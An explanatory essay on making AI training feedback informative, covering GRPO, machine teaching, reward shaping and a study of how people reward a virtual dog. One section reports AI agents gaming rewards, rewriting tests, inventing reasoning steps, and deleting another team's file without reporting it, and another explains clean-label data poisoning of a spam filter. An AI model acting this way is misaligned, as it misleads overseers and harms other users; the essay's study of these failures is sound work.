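# Designing AI feedback to be informative as well as correct

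## Correct feedback and informative feedback

Much of a modern language model's training relies on feedback. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it or comments on it, and training software adjusts the model to make better answers more likely. Developers have good reason to ask whether this feedback is correct, meaning that it agrees with what they want from the model. But correct feedback can still teach very little, and researchers increasingly study what makes feedback informative, meaning able to move a particular learner a long way towards the goal.

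Feedback can always be correct and still give a learner little information. Suppose a learner has to find the four-digit code to a lock, from 0000 to 9999. One teacher answers each guess with "right" or "wrong". Each "wrong" rules out only one code, so the learner needs about 5,000 tries on average and may need 10,000. Another teacher marks each digit of the guess separately. The learner can then try 0000, 1111, 2222 and so on. After 8888, it knows where every digit from 0 to 8 belongs and that any remaining place must hold a 9, so it opens the lock by the tenth guess at the latest. Both teachers are always correct, but the learner needs far fewer tries with the second because each reply can rule out many codes at once.

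In information theory, the code holds about 13.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first "right" or "wrong" carries only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the first guess was almost certain to be wrong. The first set of digit marks carries about 1.9 bits. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, derive a similar gap for reasoning problems. Their measure of difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps if the learner gets one verdict on the whole solution, but only linearly if it finds out which step went wrong first.

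These figures hold for a learner that knows nothing yet. If the learner already has the first three digits, the second teacher has no advantage, because ten codes remain and a wrong guess rules out one of them whether the reply is "wrong" or a cross against the last digit. A learner that keeps guessing 0000 learns nothing more from either teacher after the first reply. If the learner's training method discards the digit marks and keeps only whether all four were right, it may again need 10,000 tries, however detailed the replies were. So it makes little sense to call a signal informative without specifying the learner and its stage of learning.

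### Three properties of a training signal

Correctness, informativeness and resistance to gaming are separate properties, and a signal can have one without the others.

Correct feedback agrees with the true objective, for example by ranking the better of two answers higher. An evaluator can test this without a learner by comparing the teacher's verdicts on a set of answers with the truth.

Informative feedback moves this learner, in its present state, a long way towards the true objective, and it can do so without being perfectly correct. If the teacher that marks digits gets each mark wrong one time in twenty, at random, the learner can guess each of the ten repeated-digit codes five times and then pick, for each place, the digit that was marked right most often. After fifty guesses, it will know the code more than 99 times in 100. Most learners would do far better with this teacher than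 with the one that makes no mistakes but says only "right" or "wrong".

Resistance to gaming concerns what happens after the learner has trained hard to raise its score. Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the score without achieving what it stands for. Suppose a program checks each guess at a lock's code against a copy stored in a file, and the learner can write to that file. The learner could replace the stored code with its own last guess. From then on, the program would mark that guess right, even though it doesn't open the lock. Giving every answer the same score would prevent this kind of gaming, but the learner would learn nothing from the feedback.

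### How feedback trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and repeats. When researchers focus on these probabilities, they call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

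Where the reward comes from varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual formula makes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

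A difference of 0.1 then corresponds to a preference of about 52% for A, and a difference of 3 to about 95%. The developers train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that another AI model compares the answers. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip the reward model and use a program to check the final answer or run tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

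The reward scores an answer but does not show what the policy should have written. Training uses that score through the policy gradient, a rule for adjusting the model's parameters. The model writes several answers, and each gets a reward. For each answer, the training software works out which small changes to the parameters would make that answer more likely. It moves the parameters in that direction if the answer did better than expected and in the opposite direction if it did worse, by an amount proportional to the difference. Researchers call this difference the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average from the same point.

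One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), estimates the average in the simplest way available. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

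If a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, which become about 1.73 and −0.58 after dividing by the standard deviation. But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As in the lock example with the "right" or "wrong" teacher, the model then learns nothing from the problem, even though the checker judged all eight answers correctly.

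A single score also doesn't separate the good steps in a solution from the bad ones. When only the final answer is rewarded, basic GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, even if there are thousands. It therefore rewards a muddled detour if the answer is correct, and penalizes all the sound work before a slip in the last line.

Developers have tried several forms of feedback richer than an outcome reward, which scores only the finished answer. A process reward scores each intermediate step and generally comes from a process reward model trained for the purpose. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an answer and perhaps how to repair it. The model that writes the critique is the critic, and the model that writes and revises the answer is the actor. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, which a judge model checks one by one.

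### What research on human learning suggests

Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Teach You*, reviewed the education literature for ideas that designers of feedback for language models could borrow. In one study from that literature, a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi, feedback made the learner's performance worse in 38% of the cases analysed. Borges and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that feedback must be something the learner can act on and must suit the person receiving it. They leave out topics that have no obvious counterpart in a language model, such as the effect of feedback on a student's motivation.

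Borges and colleagues also sort the content of feedback into four kinds. In the lock example, "Your second digit is wrong" describes the learner's status, and "The code is 4071" states the goal. "Keep the digits you have confirmed and change the rest" is procedural. "A code may use the same digit twice" is peripheral, meaning that it gives background that clarifies the task. Machine learning researchers had mostly chosen among these kinds unsystematically. Of the earlier studies that Borges and colleagues classified, thirteen gave the model information about its status and only three showed it the goal. A single study often mixed kinds of feedback as though they were interchangeable.

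Borges and colleagues criticize preference data more sharply. A label that ranks answer A above answer B gives little indication of how good either one is or how to improve them. That seems right for a single label, although a reward model can learn a good deal from many thousands of such comparisons. It is unclear whether the rest of their framework carries over from pupils to models. They present it as grounded in theory and did not test it on language models.

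### Contrast, margins and current mistakes

Three main properties could make one correct signal more informative than another: the contrast it exposes between outputs, the margins it puts between them, and how well it targets the learner's current mistakes.

A contrast is a difference between outputs that the feedback makes visible to the learner. If the code is 4071, the guesses 4072 and 9999 both come back as "wrong", although the first has three digits in place. Marking each digit shows the difference. An outcome reward hides similar differences in mathematics, where a proof with one slip in its last line and a page of nonsense may both score zero. The learner also has to produce outputs that differ. Feedback that could separate a brilliant answer from a poor one doesn't help while all the learner's answers are equally poor, so researchers look at reward variance, the spread of reward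 over the outputs that the learner is likely to produce for one prompt.

A margin is how much better one output scores than another. Suppose one reward model scores three answers at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another scores the same answers at 9, 5 and 1. Both rank the answers the same way, so they will score equally well on any test that checks only the order. The second model pushes the policy about 400 times as hard under a plain policy gradient, but under GRPO with division by the standard deviation the two produce identical advantages, because the division removes the overall scale and leaves only the relative spacing. Wide margins are therefore not informative in themselves, since the training method may erase them.

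To be informative, feedback also has to address mistakes the learner still makes. A learner that already knows the first digit gains nothing from hearing about it again, and a critic that explains an error the model no longer makes is correct but useless. Borges and colleagues note that guessing and systematic errors of reasoning reflect different degrees of understanding, which suggests that they call for different feedback. They cite an experiment in which separate reward models for different kinds of error, such as errors of fact and irrelevance, gave better results than a single overall score. That is encouraging for targeted feedback, but separate scores also expose more contrast, so the experiment cannot establish whether the targeting or the contrast caused the improvement.

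### Why gaming is hard to avoid

More detailed feedback has a drawback, because the learner can try to raise each extra part of a score separately. This is a problem because developers almost always train on a measurable proxy, such as a reward model's score, rather than on the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such proxies fail. Early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. As training continues, the policy starts to produce answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and a high score on these can stop indicating quality. A reward model may fail on such answers even if it passed every test of correctness on ordinary ones.

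The survey reports that policies trained on human preferences drift towards long answers, agreement with the user and an authoritative tone, because these often coincided with approval in the data. Checking final answers by program removes much of that incentive, but it doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can guess the answer and invent the steps. Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) may rewrite the tests meant to check their work. Wang and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for cases where true performance falls as the proxy score rises. The looser, more common usage also covers cases where the score rises and true performance stays the same.

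Current models still do this, at very different rates. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. In one example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The estimates are rough, and the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, but uncertainty of that size cannot explain a gap of sixty percentage points. Gray Swan tests finished models, so its figures show how often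 they cheat but not which training signals, if any, taught them to.

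## Machine teaching of a simple rule

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data for a particular learner. The teacher already knows the right model and looks for the smallest training set that will lead the learner to it, whereas in ordinary machine learning the learner fits a model to whatever data it receives. The setting is idealized, but researchers can use it to calculate how informative a lesson is.

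It may seem odd to teach a model that the teacher already has. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but can't transfer that ability directly into students' minds, and so has to pick instructive samples. They write the teacher's task as one optimization problem with another inside it:

minimize TeachingRisk(model) + price × TeachingCost(data)

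where model = MachineLearning(data)

The teaching risk measures how far the learner's model falls short of the target. The teaching cost is often just the number of examples, and the weight on that cost sets how much error the teacher would accept to use one fewer example. The second line represents the learner's training, so the teacher has to predict what model the learner would end up with from each possible training set. Even simple versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method solves every case.

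### Two examples instead of a thousand

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the threshold are labeled positive, and numbers below it are labeled negative. The learner should locate the threshold to within 0.001.

A learner given random examples needs about 1,000. With n random numbers, neighbouring examples lie about 1/n apart on average, and the learner can't tell where the threshold falls between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. A learner that picks its own questions, which researchers call active learning, needs only about ten. Each question is about the middle of the remaining interval and halves it, so ten questions shrink it to 1/1,024.

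A teacher that knows the threshold needs two examples. If the threshold is 0.5, the teacher can show that 0.4995 is negative and 0.5005 is positive, and any learner that fits both examples must put the threshold between them. For a precision of one millionth, a learner would need about a million random examples or about twenty active queries, but the teacher would still need only two examples. Every label is correct in all three cases, so the difference comes from the choice of numbers to label.

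Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a general measure. For each rule that the learner might have to learn, they take the smallest set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the rule that needs the most examples:

teaching dimension = max over rules (size of the smallest set that singles out the rule)

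If thresholds can only be multiples of 0.001, the teaching dimension is two. The examples have to work for every learner that fits its data, which stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in advance, such as showing the number 0.037 to mean "the threshold is in position 37", whatever the number's label.

Some very simple sets of rules are hard to teach. Suppose a learner has to find out which of 1,000 switches, if any, is broken, and knows that at most one is. If switch 412 is broken, a single example is enough. But if they all work, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because any switch left out could be the broken one. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000. If the learner knew from the start that exactly one switch was broken, the teaching dimension would be one. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a set of rules is as hard to teach as its size allows, removing one particular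 rule brings the teaching dimension down to one.

### The same lesson for different learners

A teacher that knows how the learner chooses among the rules that fit can use examples much farther from the threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, it can show that 0.2 is negative and 0.8 is positive. A learner that always picks the midpoint then gets exactly 0.5. A learner that puts the threshold at the lowest positive example would also fit the data, but its answer would be 0.8, which is wrong by 0.3.

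One midpoint learner used in practice is the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. It places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Zhu and colleagues show that two points can teach it any flat boundary, however many dimensions the data have. Goldman and Kearns's definition does not capture this result, because it requires examples that work for every learner that fits the data. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends the measure to learners that select one model by optimization, as most modern ones do.

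A false example sometimes teaches better than a true one. Suppose a learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin, and the correct line is y = x. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, learns the correct slope of 1 from the single example x = 1, y = 1. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ on large slopes, and learns a slope of xy / (x² + λ). With λ = 1, it learns a slope of 0.5 from the same example. The teacher can correct for this by showing x = 1, y = 2, which is not on the line but produces a slope of 1.

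That only works if the teacher is right about the learner. The false example produces a slope of 2/3 if λ is really 2, and a slope of 2 if the learner uses ordinary least squares. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher that doesn't know λ cannot guarantee the exact slope with any finite training set, but it can probe the learner. It could show the true example, ask for a prediction at x = 1, and work out from the answer 0.5 that λ is 1. If the answers are noisy, it will need several probes. A teacher that must use one training set for a class of different learners generally can't teach them all perfectly, and has to decide whether to favour the average learner or the worst-off. Developers may face a similar choice if they reuse a critic they trained to help one particular actor.

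### Adapting to the learner's current state

The lessons so far are fixed sets of examples. Most modern models learn in small steps, and the best next example can change after each step. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher that sees the learner's current parameters and picks one example at a time. The learner then takes one step of gradient descent, which moves its parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on that example.

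A correct example can make this learner worse. Suppose it has to learn a slope of 1, starts at 0, and uses a step size of 0.1 with the usual squared-error loss. All the examples lie on the true line. One step from 0 on the example x = 1, y = 1 moves the slope to 0.1, and one step from 0 on x = 3, y = 3 moves it to 0.9. But one step from 0 on x = 5, y = 5 moves it to 2.5, further from 1 than it started.

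Liu and colleagues split the effect of an example into two parts:

new squared distance = old squared distance + step² × difficulty − 2 × step × usefulness

Difficulty is the squared size of the gradient, which reflects how strongly the example moves the learner. Usefulness measures how far that movement goes toward the target. For x = 5, the difficulty term adds 6.25 and the usefulness term subtracts only 5, so the squared distance rises from 1 to 2.25. The teacher picks the example that makes the new squared distance smallest. Early on, when errors and gradients are large, this tends to favour easy examples. Near the target, overshooting is less likely, and the most useful examples are often difficult. When the teacher chose images of handwritten digits, it did start with easy ones and move on to harder ones.

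Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of teaching is exponentially faster than using random examples. Each tenfold gain in precision then requires roughly the same number of extra examples. With random examples, each such gain requires about ten times as many examples, according to *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (2018). The proof requires a teacher that can construct or at least rescale its examples. In most of the experiments, the teacher could only pick from a fixed pool, but the learners still improved faster. Learners given the same selected examples without the teacher's ordering learned more slowly.

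The teacher may not need access to the learner's parameters. Liu and colleagues also tested a teacher that receives only the learner's outputs and uses them to build its own imitation of the learner. On the handwritten digits, this teacher sped up learning almost as much as the one with full access. But most of these learners were simple linear models, and the largest were the final layers of small image-recognition networks.

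### Poisoning as harmful teaching

In data poisoning, an attacker who tampers with training data solves the same optimization problem as a teacher, but with a harmful target model. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the attacker tries to bring the learned model close to this target while changing the existing data as little as possible, to avoid detection.

An attacker may not need any false labels. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score, messages scoring 0.5 or more are spam, and the filter sets its threshold at the midpoint between its examples. An attacker who chooses the two examples can supply a legitimate message scoring 0.48 and a spam message scoring 0.96. The filter will then set its threshold at 0.72 and let through all the spam scoring between 0.5 and 0.72, even though a check of the labels would find no errors.

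A learner that needs few examples from a good teacher may also need few from an attacker. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) points out that optimal teaching measures both the power and the limits of such attacks, which can also help defenders. If the best teacher would need 100 examples to teach the harmful target, an attacker can't do it with fewer.

### Learning from language feedback

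Labels are a narrow kind of signal, and much of the feedback language models receive is text. Xu and colleagues provide a theory of how much a learner can gain from text feedback. In each round, the learner takes an action and reads a comment on it, but never sees the reward the action earns. In their Battleship test, for example, hitting a ship without sinking it earns half a point, but the learner is told only about the hit. The aim is to limit regret, the total reward lost by not taking the best action every time.

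The learner considers hypotheses, which are written descriptions of how the task works. Each hypothesis determines the reward and the kind of feedback that every action would get. A verifier checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback so far, but a consistent hypothesis may still be false.

Xu and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, before each new action, two hypotheses can still agree with essentially all the earlier feedback but disagree about the new action's reward. If the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine every action's reward.

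The gap described earlier between one verdict on a whole solution and feedback on the first wrong step is a difference in transfer eluder dimension. The table adds two richer kinds of feedback. Its figures ignore constant factors, and the last column is for ten steps with 20 options each.

| Feedback on an attempt | Growth, with S options for each of L steps | Ten steps, 20 options |
|---|---|---|
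| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | about 10 trillion |
| Which step went wrong first | S × L | 200 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

The exponential gap appears here because the reward is all or nothing, like the "right" or "wrong" reply to each guess at the lock's code. If the reward gave credit for each correct step, there would be much less to gain from richer feedback. Rich feedback also doesn't always help. If it is random text, for example, the dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that feedback is no harder to learn from than reward if it distinguishes any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

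Xu and colleagues also designed an algorithm, HELiX, that in each round discards the hypotheses that no longer fit the feedback. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts, so either it earns that reward or the hypothesis turns out to be too optimistic. They prove that, for a fixed task with a finite dimension, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

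The practical version asks a language model for a few hypotheses and the best action under each, then has a model score every action under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, this method earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than a baseline that considered one hypothesis at a time. It also used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The tests did not change the model's parameters, so they show that the model can use feedback within a conversation, but not that training on such feedback would work as well.

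The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered, that the learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies, and that the verifier is right on average, so that no false hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in about 96% of steps. That is encouraging for a small board game, but it is much less clear that a model would list the right hypothesis for an open-ended task. If the verifier or the reward estimates are slightly but consistently wrong, the guarantee weakens, and some regret may remain in every round.

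The transfer eluder dimension can also overstate the difficulty of learning. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the value of the others, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner only has to follow the advice. HELiX handles this case because it stops exploring once the same action is best under all its hypotheses. Xu and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a measure that also handles it.

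### Teaching a reward function across environments

A teacher may also want to convey a goal that the learner can pursue in new environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied learners that infer a reward function from four kinds of feedback. A demonstration shows the best behaviour, and a comparison shows which of two paths is better. A correction improves on the learner's own path, and an emergency stop halts the learner. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and the fewer that remain, the more informative the feedback is.

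The most informative kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. In a small grid world, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions at every budget tested, from one piece of feedback to twenty. A demonstration implies that the chosen action beats the alternatives at every step, while a comparison implies only that one path is better than another. But with unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most reward functions, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones, which demonstrations of the best behaviour never do.

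Even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to teach a reward. If the training environment contains no lava, feedback on paths through it can't reveal how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose an algorithm, HSCOT, that chooses environments as well as feedback. It lists all the facts about the reward that the training environments could reveal, then keeps adding the environment that reveals the most new facts until it has covered them all. It chooses individual pieces of feedback in the same way. Goldman and Kearns had already shown that finding the smallest teaching set is a covering problem of this kind, in which each example covers the wrong rules it eliminates.

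Larian and colleagues compared HSCOT with uniform teaching, which picks the same amount of feedback at random across the environments. They generated 50 environments of each of two types and kept ten of each for testing. In the plain grid worlds, learners taught by HSCOT had no regret in the unseen environments with any kind of feedback, while learners taught uniformly had substantial regret. In grids with lava, learners taught by HSCOT had regret close to zero. Emergency stops were the weakest signal in the lava grids, with an average regret of 0.188 across all 50 environments in one set of results, compared with zero for each of the other three kinds of feedback.

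Under uniform teaching in the lava grids, however, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the learner entered lava, the event that mattered most for the reward, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava. Comparisons can therefore be uninformative if the teacher chooses the wrong pairs, even though they are powerful in theory.

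These results show the value of choosing feedback well, but the conditions were favorable. The teacher knew the true reward and the layout of every training environment, and its feedback contained no errors. The reward was a weighted sum of a few known features. Random selection is also a weak baseline, so the comparison can't show how HSCOT would perform against another carefully designed teacher.

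### Where language models break the assumptions

Developers of language models lack most of what these teachers know, and they have no target model. They can instead measure the teaching risk by the score on an evaluation set, as Zhu and colleagues allow, but the quality of the evaluation then limits the quality of the lesson, and the learner may score well without learning what the developers intended.

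Developers know the learning rule, since they wrote the training software, but they can't reliably predict what one update will do to a model with billions of parameters. The speed-up that Liu and colleagues proved relies on a linear model whose error surface has a single valley, and a large network has neither property. Developers also have the model's parameters, but they can't read the rules it is following directly from them. A language model doesn't keep a list of hypotheses and delete one at each counterexample. It may repeat a mistake after a correction, or get one problem right and still fail a similar one.

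In reinforcement learning, the teacher also has less control over the examples, because it chooses the prompts and the feedback but the policy writes the answers. The teacher can contrast two nearly identical answers on either side of a boundary only if the policy produces them or the teacher supplies them.

A developer can treat the model as a black box, train it on different data and keep whatever works best, but each attempt requires a training run. It takes less compute to probe the model by sampling several answers to a problem and estimating how often it solves it. This estimate gives only a rough picture of the model's state, and it goes out of date as training continues.

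## Reward shaping and the loops it can create

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own attempts, but a teacher can still change the reward. Reward shaping means adding extra reward along the way to a goal, so that the learner gets some signal before it first succeeds. Without it, a learner in a large maze may wander for thousands of steps and receive nothing but zeros, which are correct but don't tell it which way to turn. With shaping, the learner trains on a sum:

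training reward = true reward + shaping reward

The learner then maximizes the sum, and the behaviour that earns the most under the sum may be useless for the original task.

In a well-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Every reward was correct in the sense that the bicycle had just moved closer to the goal.

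### A loop in numbers

Suppose a goal is three steps away. The learner gets 1 for each step towards it, nothing for a step back, and 2 more at the goal, where the task ends. It discounts by 0.9, so a reward counts for 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later and 0.81 times as much if it comes two steps later. Walking straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.33

Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

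1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

A learner that maximizes this reward will never reach the goal. Even one step away, it does better to turn back, because the last step is worth 3 and returning to the loop is worth 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74.

The outcome depends on how much the learner values future rewards. With a discount of 0.8, walking straight is worth 3.72 and the loop only 2.78, so the learner would learn the task from the same rewards. A larger reward at the goal would also fix this example, but not for a learner that doesn't discount. Klassen describes a task in which reaching the goal earns 100 points, each step loses 1 point, and each step forward earns an extra 3. A step forward and a step back therefore gain 1 point overall. With enough of these round trips, the learner can earn more than the goal is worth, and it can still collect the 100 points afterwards.

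### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that never makes such loops worthwhile. The teacher gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential works like height on a hillside. Climbing earns reward and descending costs it, so without discounting, a walk that ends where it began earns nothing.

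With discounting, the shaping reward along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on adds up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last, so after n steps the sum is only

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the goal has a potential of zero, the first term disappears when the learner reaches it. If the learner never reaches it, the discount shrinks that term towards zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every route, and the route with the most true reward is still the best.

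In the three-step example, the teacher could set the potential to minus the number of steps left, which gives −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first step forward then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and undoing it earns −0.7. The table compares the two behaviours under three rewards.

| Reward | Walking straight | Stepping back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at the goal only | 1.62 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 for each step forward | 4.33 | 5.26 |
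| The same, plus potential-based shaping | 4.62 | 3.00 |

The potential-based reward adds exactly 3 to both behaviours, so walking straight still earns 1.62 more than looping. Looping earns some of this added reward, but no more than any other route would.

Klassen sets out the proof in terms of Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines these values produces the same equation for the shaped task, and therefore

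Q in the shaped task = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the actions' ranking doesn't change. The identity also holds for suboptimal policies, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is nearly optimal for the original one. Advantages don't change either, because an action's value and the policy's average value in that state shift by the same amount.

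Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the true reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a poor policy look best unless the teacher knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result and describes all the changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

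The theorem concerns which policy is best and does not guarantee that the learner will find it any faster. Suppose the teacher in the three-step example reverses the sign of every potential. The first step forward now gives a reward of −1.2, and stepping back from there gives 0.7. The best policy is still to walk straight, because every route's total falls by the same 3, but the early rewards favor stepping back. Potential-based shaping can therefore preserve the best policy and still be uninformative, or even misleading for a while.

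The most helpful potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. In the example, these values are 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for the three positions before the goal. With these potentials, every correct step earns a training reward of 0, and a step back from the second position immediately earns −0.34. Even a learner that considers only its next reward would act perfectly. But a teacher that knows these values has already solved the task.

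In practice, teachers use rough estimates for the potential. Ng and colleagues tested a learner in a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the estimated number of moves to the goal, calculated as the distance divided by 0.8. In another grid, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Klassen concludes that potentials can help find useful shaping rewards. The benefit may be smaller in more complex systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards, although these were much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary shaping rewards.

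The theorem also takes the true reward as given, so if a learner can game that reward, potential-based shaping preserves the flaw. Literal loops are less of a concern for language models, because the text so far only grows and the model can't return to an earlier state. But a model that earned 1 for each correct reasoning step could earn more by splitting one step into two, unless the reward measured progress instead of counting steps.

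### How people reward a virtual dog

A person who trains an animal step by step also gives reward along the way. An owner who praises a dog may mean the praise as a reward to seek or as a message that the last step was right. Ho, Littman and colleagues used loops to distinguish between the two in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). People who expect the dog to maximize praise should avoid praise that makes a loop worthwhile, while people who mean praise as a message have no reason to worry about loops. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed the two original experiments and added several more in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

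The participants trained a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, along a path up the left side and across the top. The other four tiles were a garden it had to avoid. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 moves, covering every possible step on the grid. Responses from 36 of them created at least one profitable loop. One loop followed the path most of the way, cut back through the garden and returned to the start. Its six steps earned the dog an average of +1.20. Participants did not seem to think the scoldings would deter the dog, since 35 of the 39 said it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing.

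The responses fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by walking up and down. To check whether treats and shocks meant something different from words, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half could use only physical rewards and punishments, and the other half only praise and scolding. The results were almost identical, with 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of 40 in the other creating profitable loops.

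People may give generous praise at first and withdraw it once the learner improves. To test this, 37 participants trained a single scripted dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. On the last day, it walked the six-step loop and still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, which then earned an average of +0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps had fallen but not disappeared. Participants seem to phase out praise, but too slowly for a learner that exploits loops.

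The strongest test used learners that responded to the feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained one of six algorithms. Four of these maximized reward, and the other two treated the feedback as a message about which policy the teacher wanted. A message-reading learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

belief in a policy ∝ prior belief × probability of this feedback if that policy were the target

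Praise for a step makes every policy that includes the step more likely. Further praise for the same step can only confirm this, so the learner has no reason to repeat the step to get more praise.

All six algorithms learned to stay on the path, but only the learners that interpreted feedback as a message reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximizing learners walked back and forth to collect praise. Participants did not praise them less for this. In one experiment, they gave the most praise to the learners that could plan ahead, which were also the best at exploiting that praise. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old on the way to the bathroom.

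The reward-maximizing learners could learn the task from different feedback. When Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, all six algorithms eventually learned it. The earlier failures therefore came from a mismatch between the feedback and the way the learners used it. Praise that was informative when read as a message became harmful when these learners added it up.

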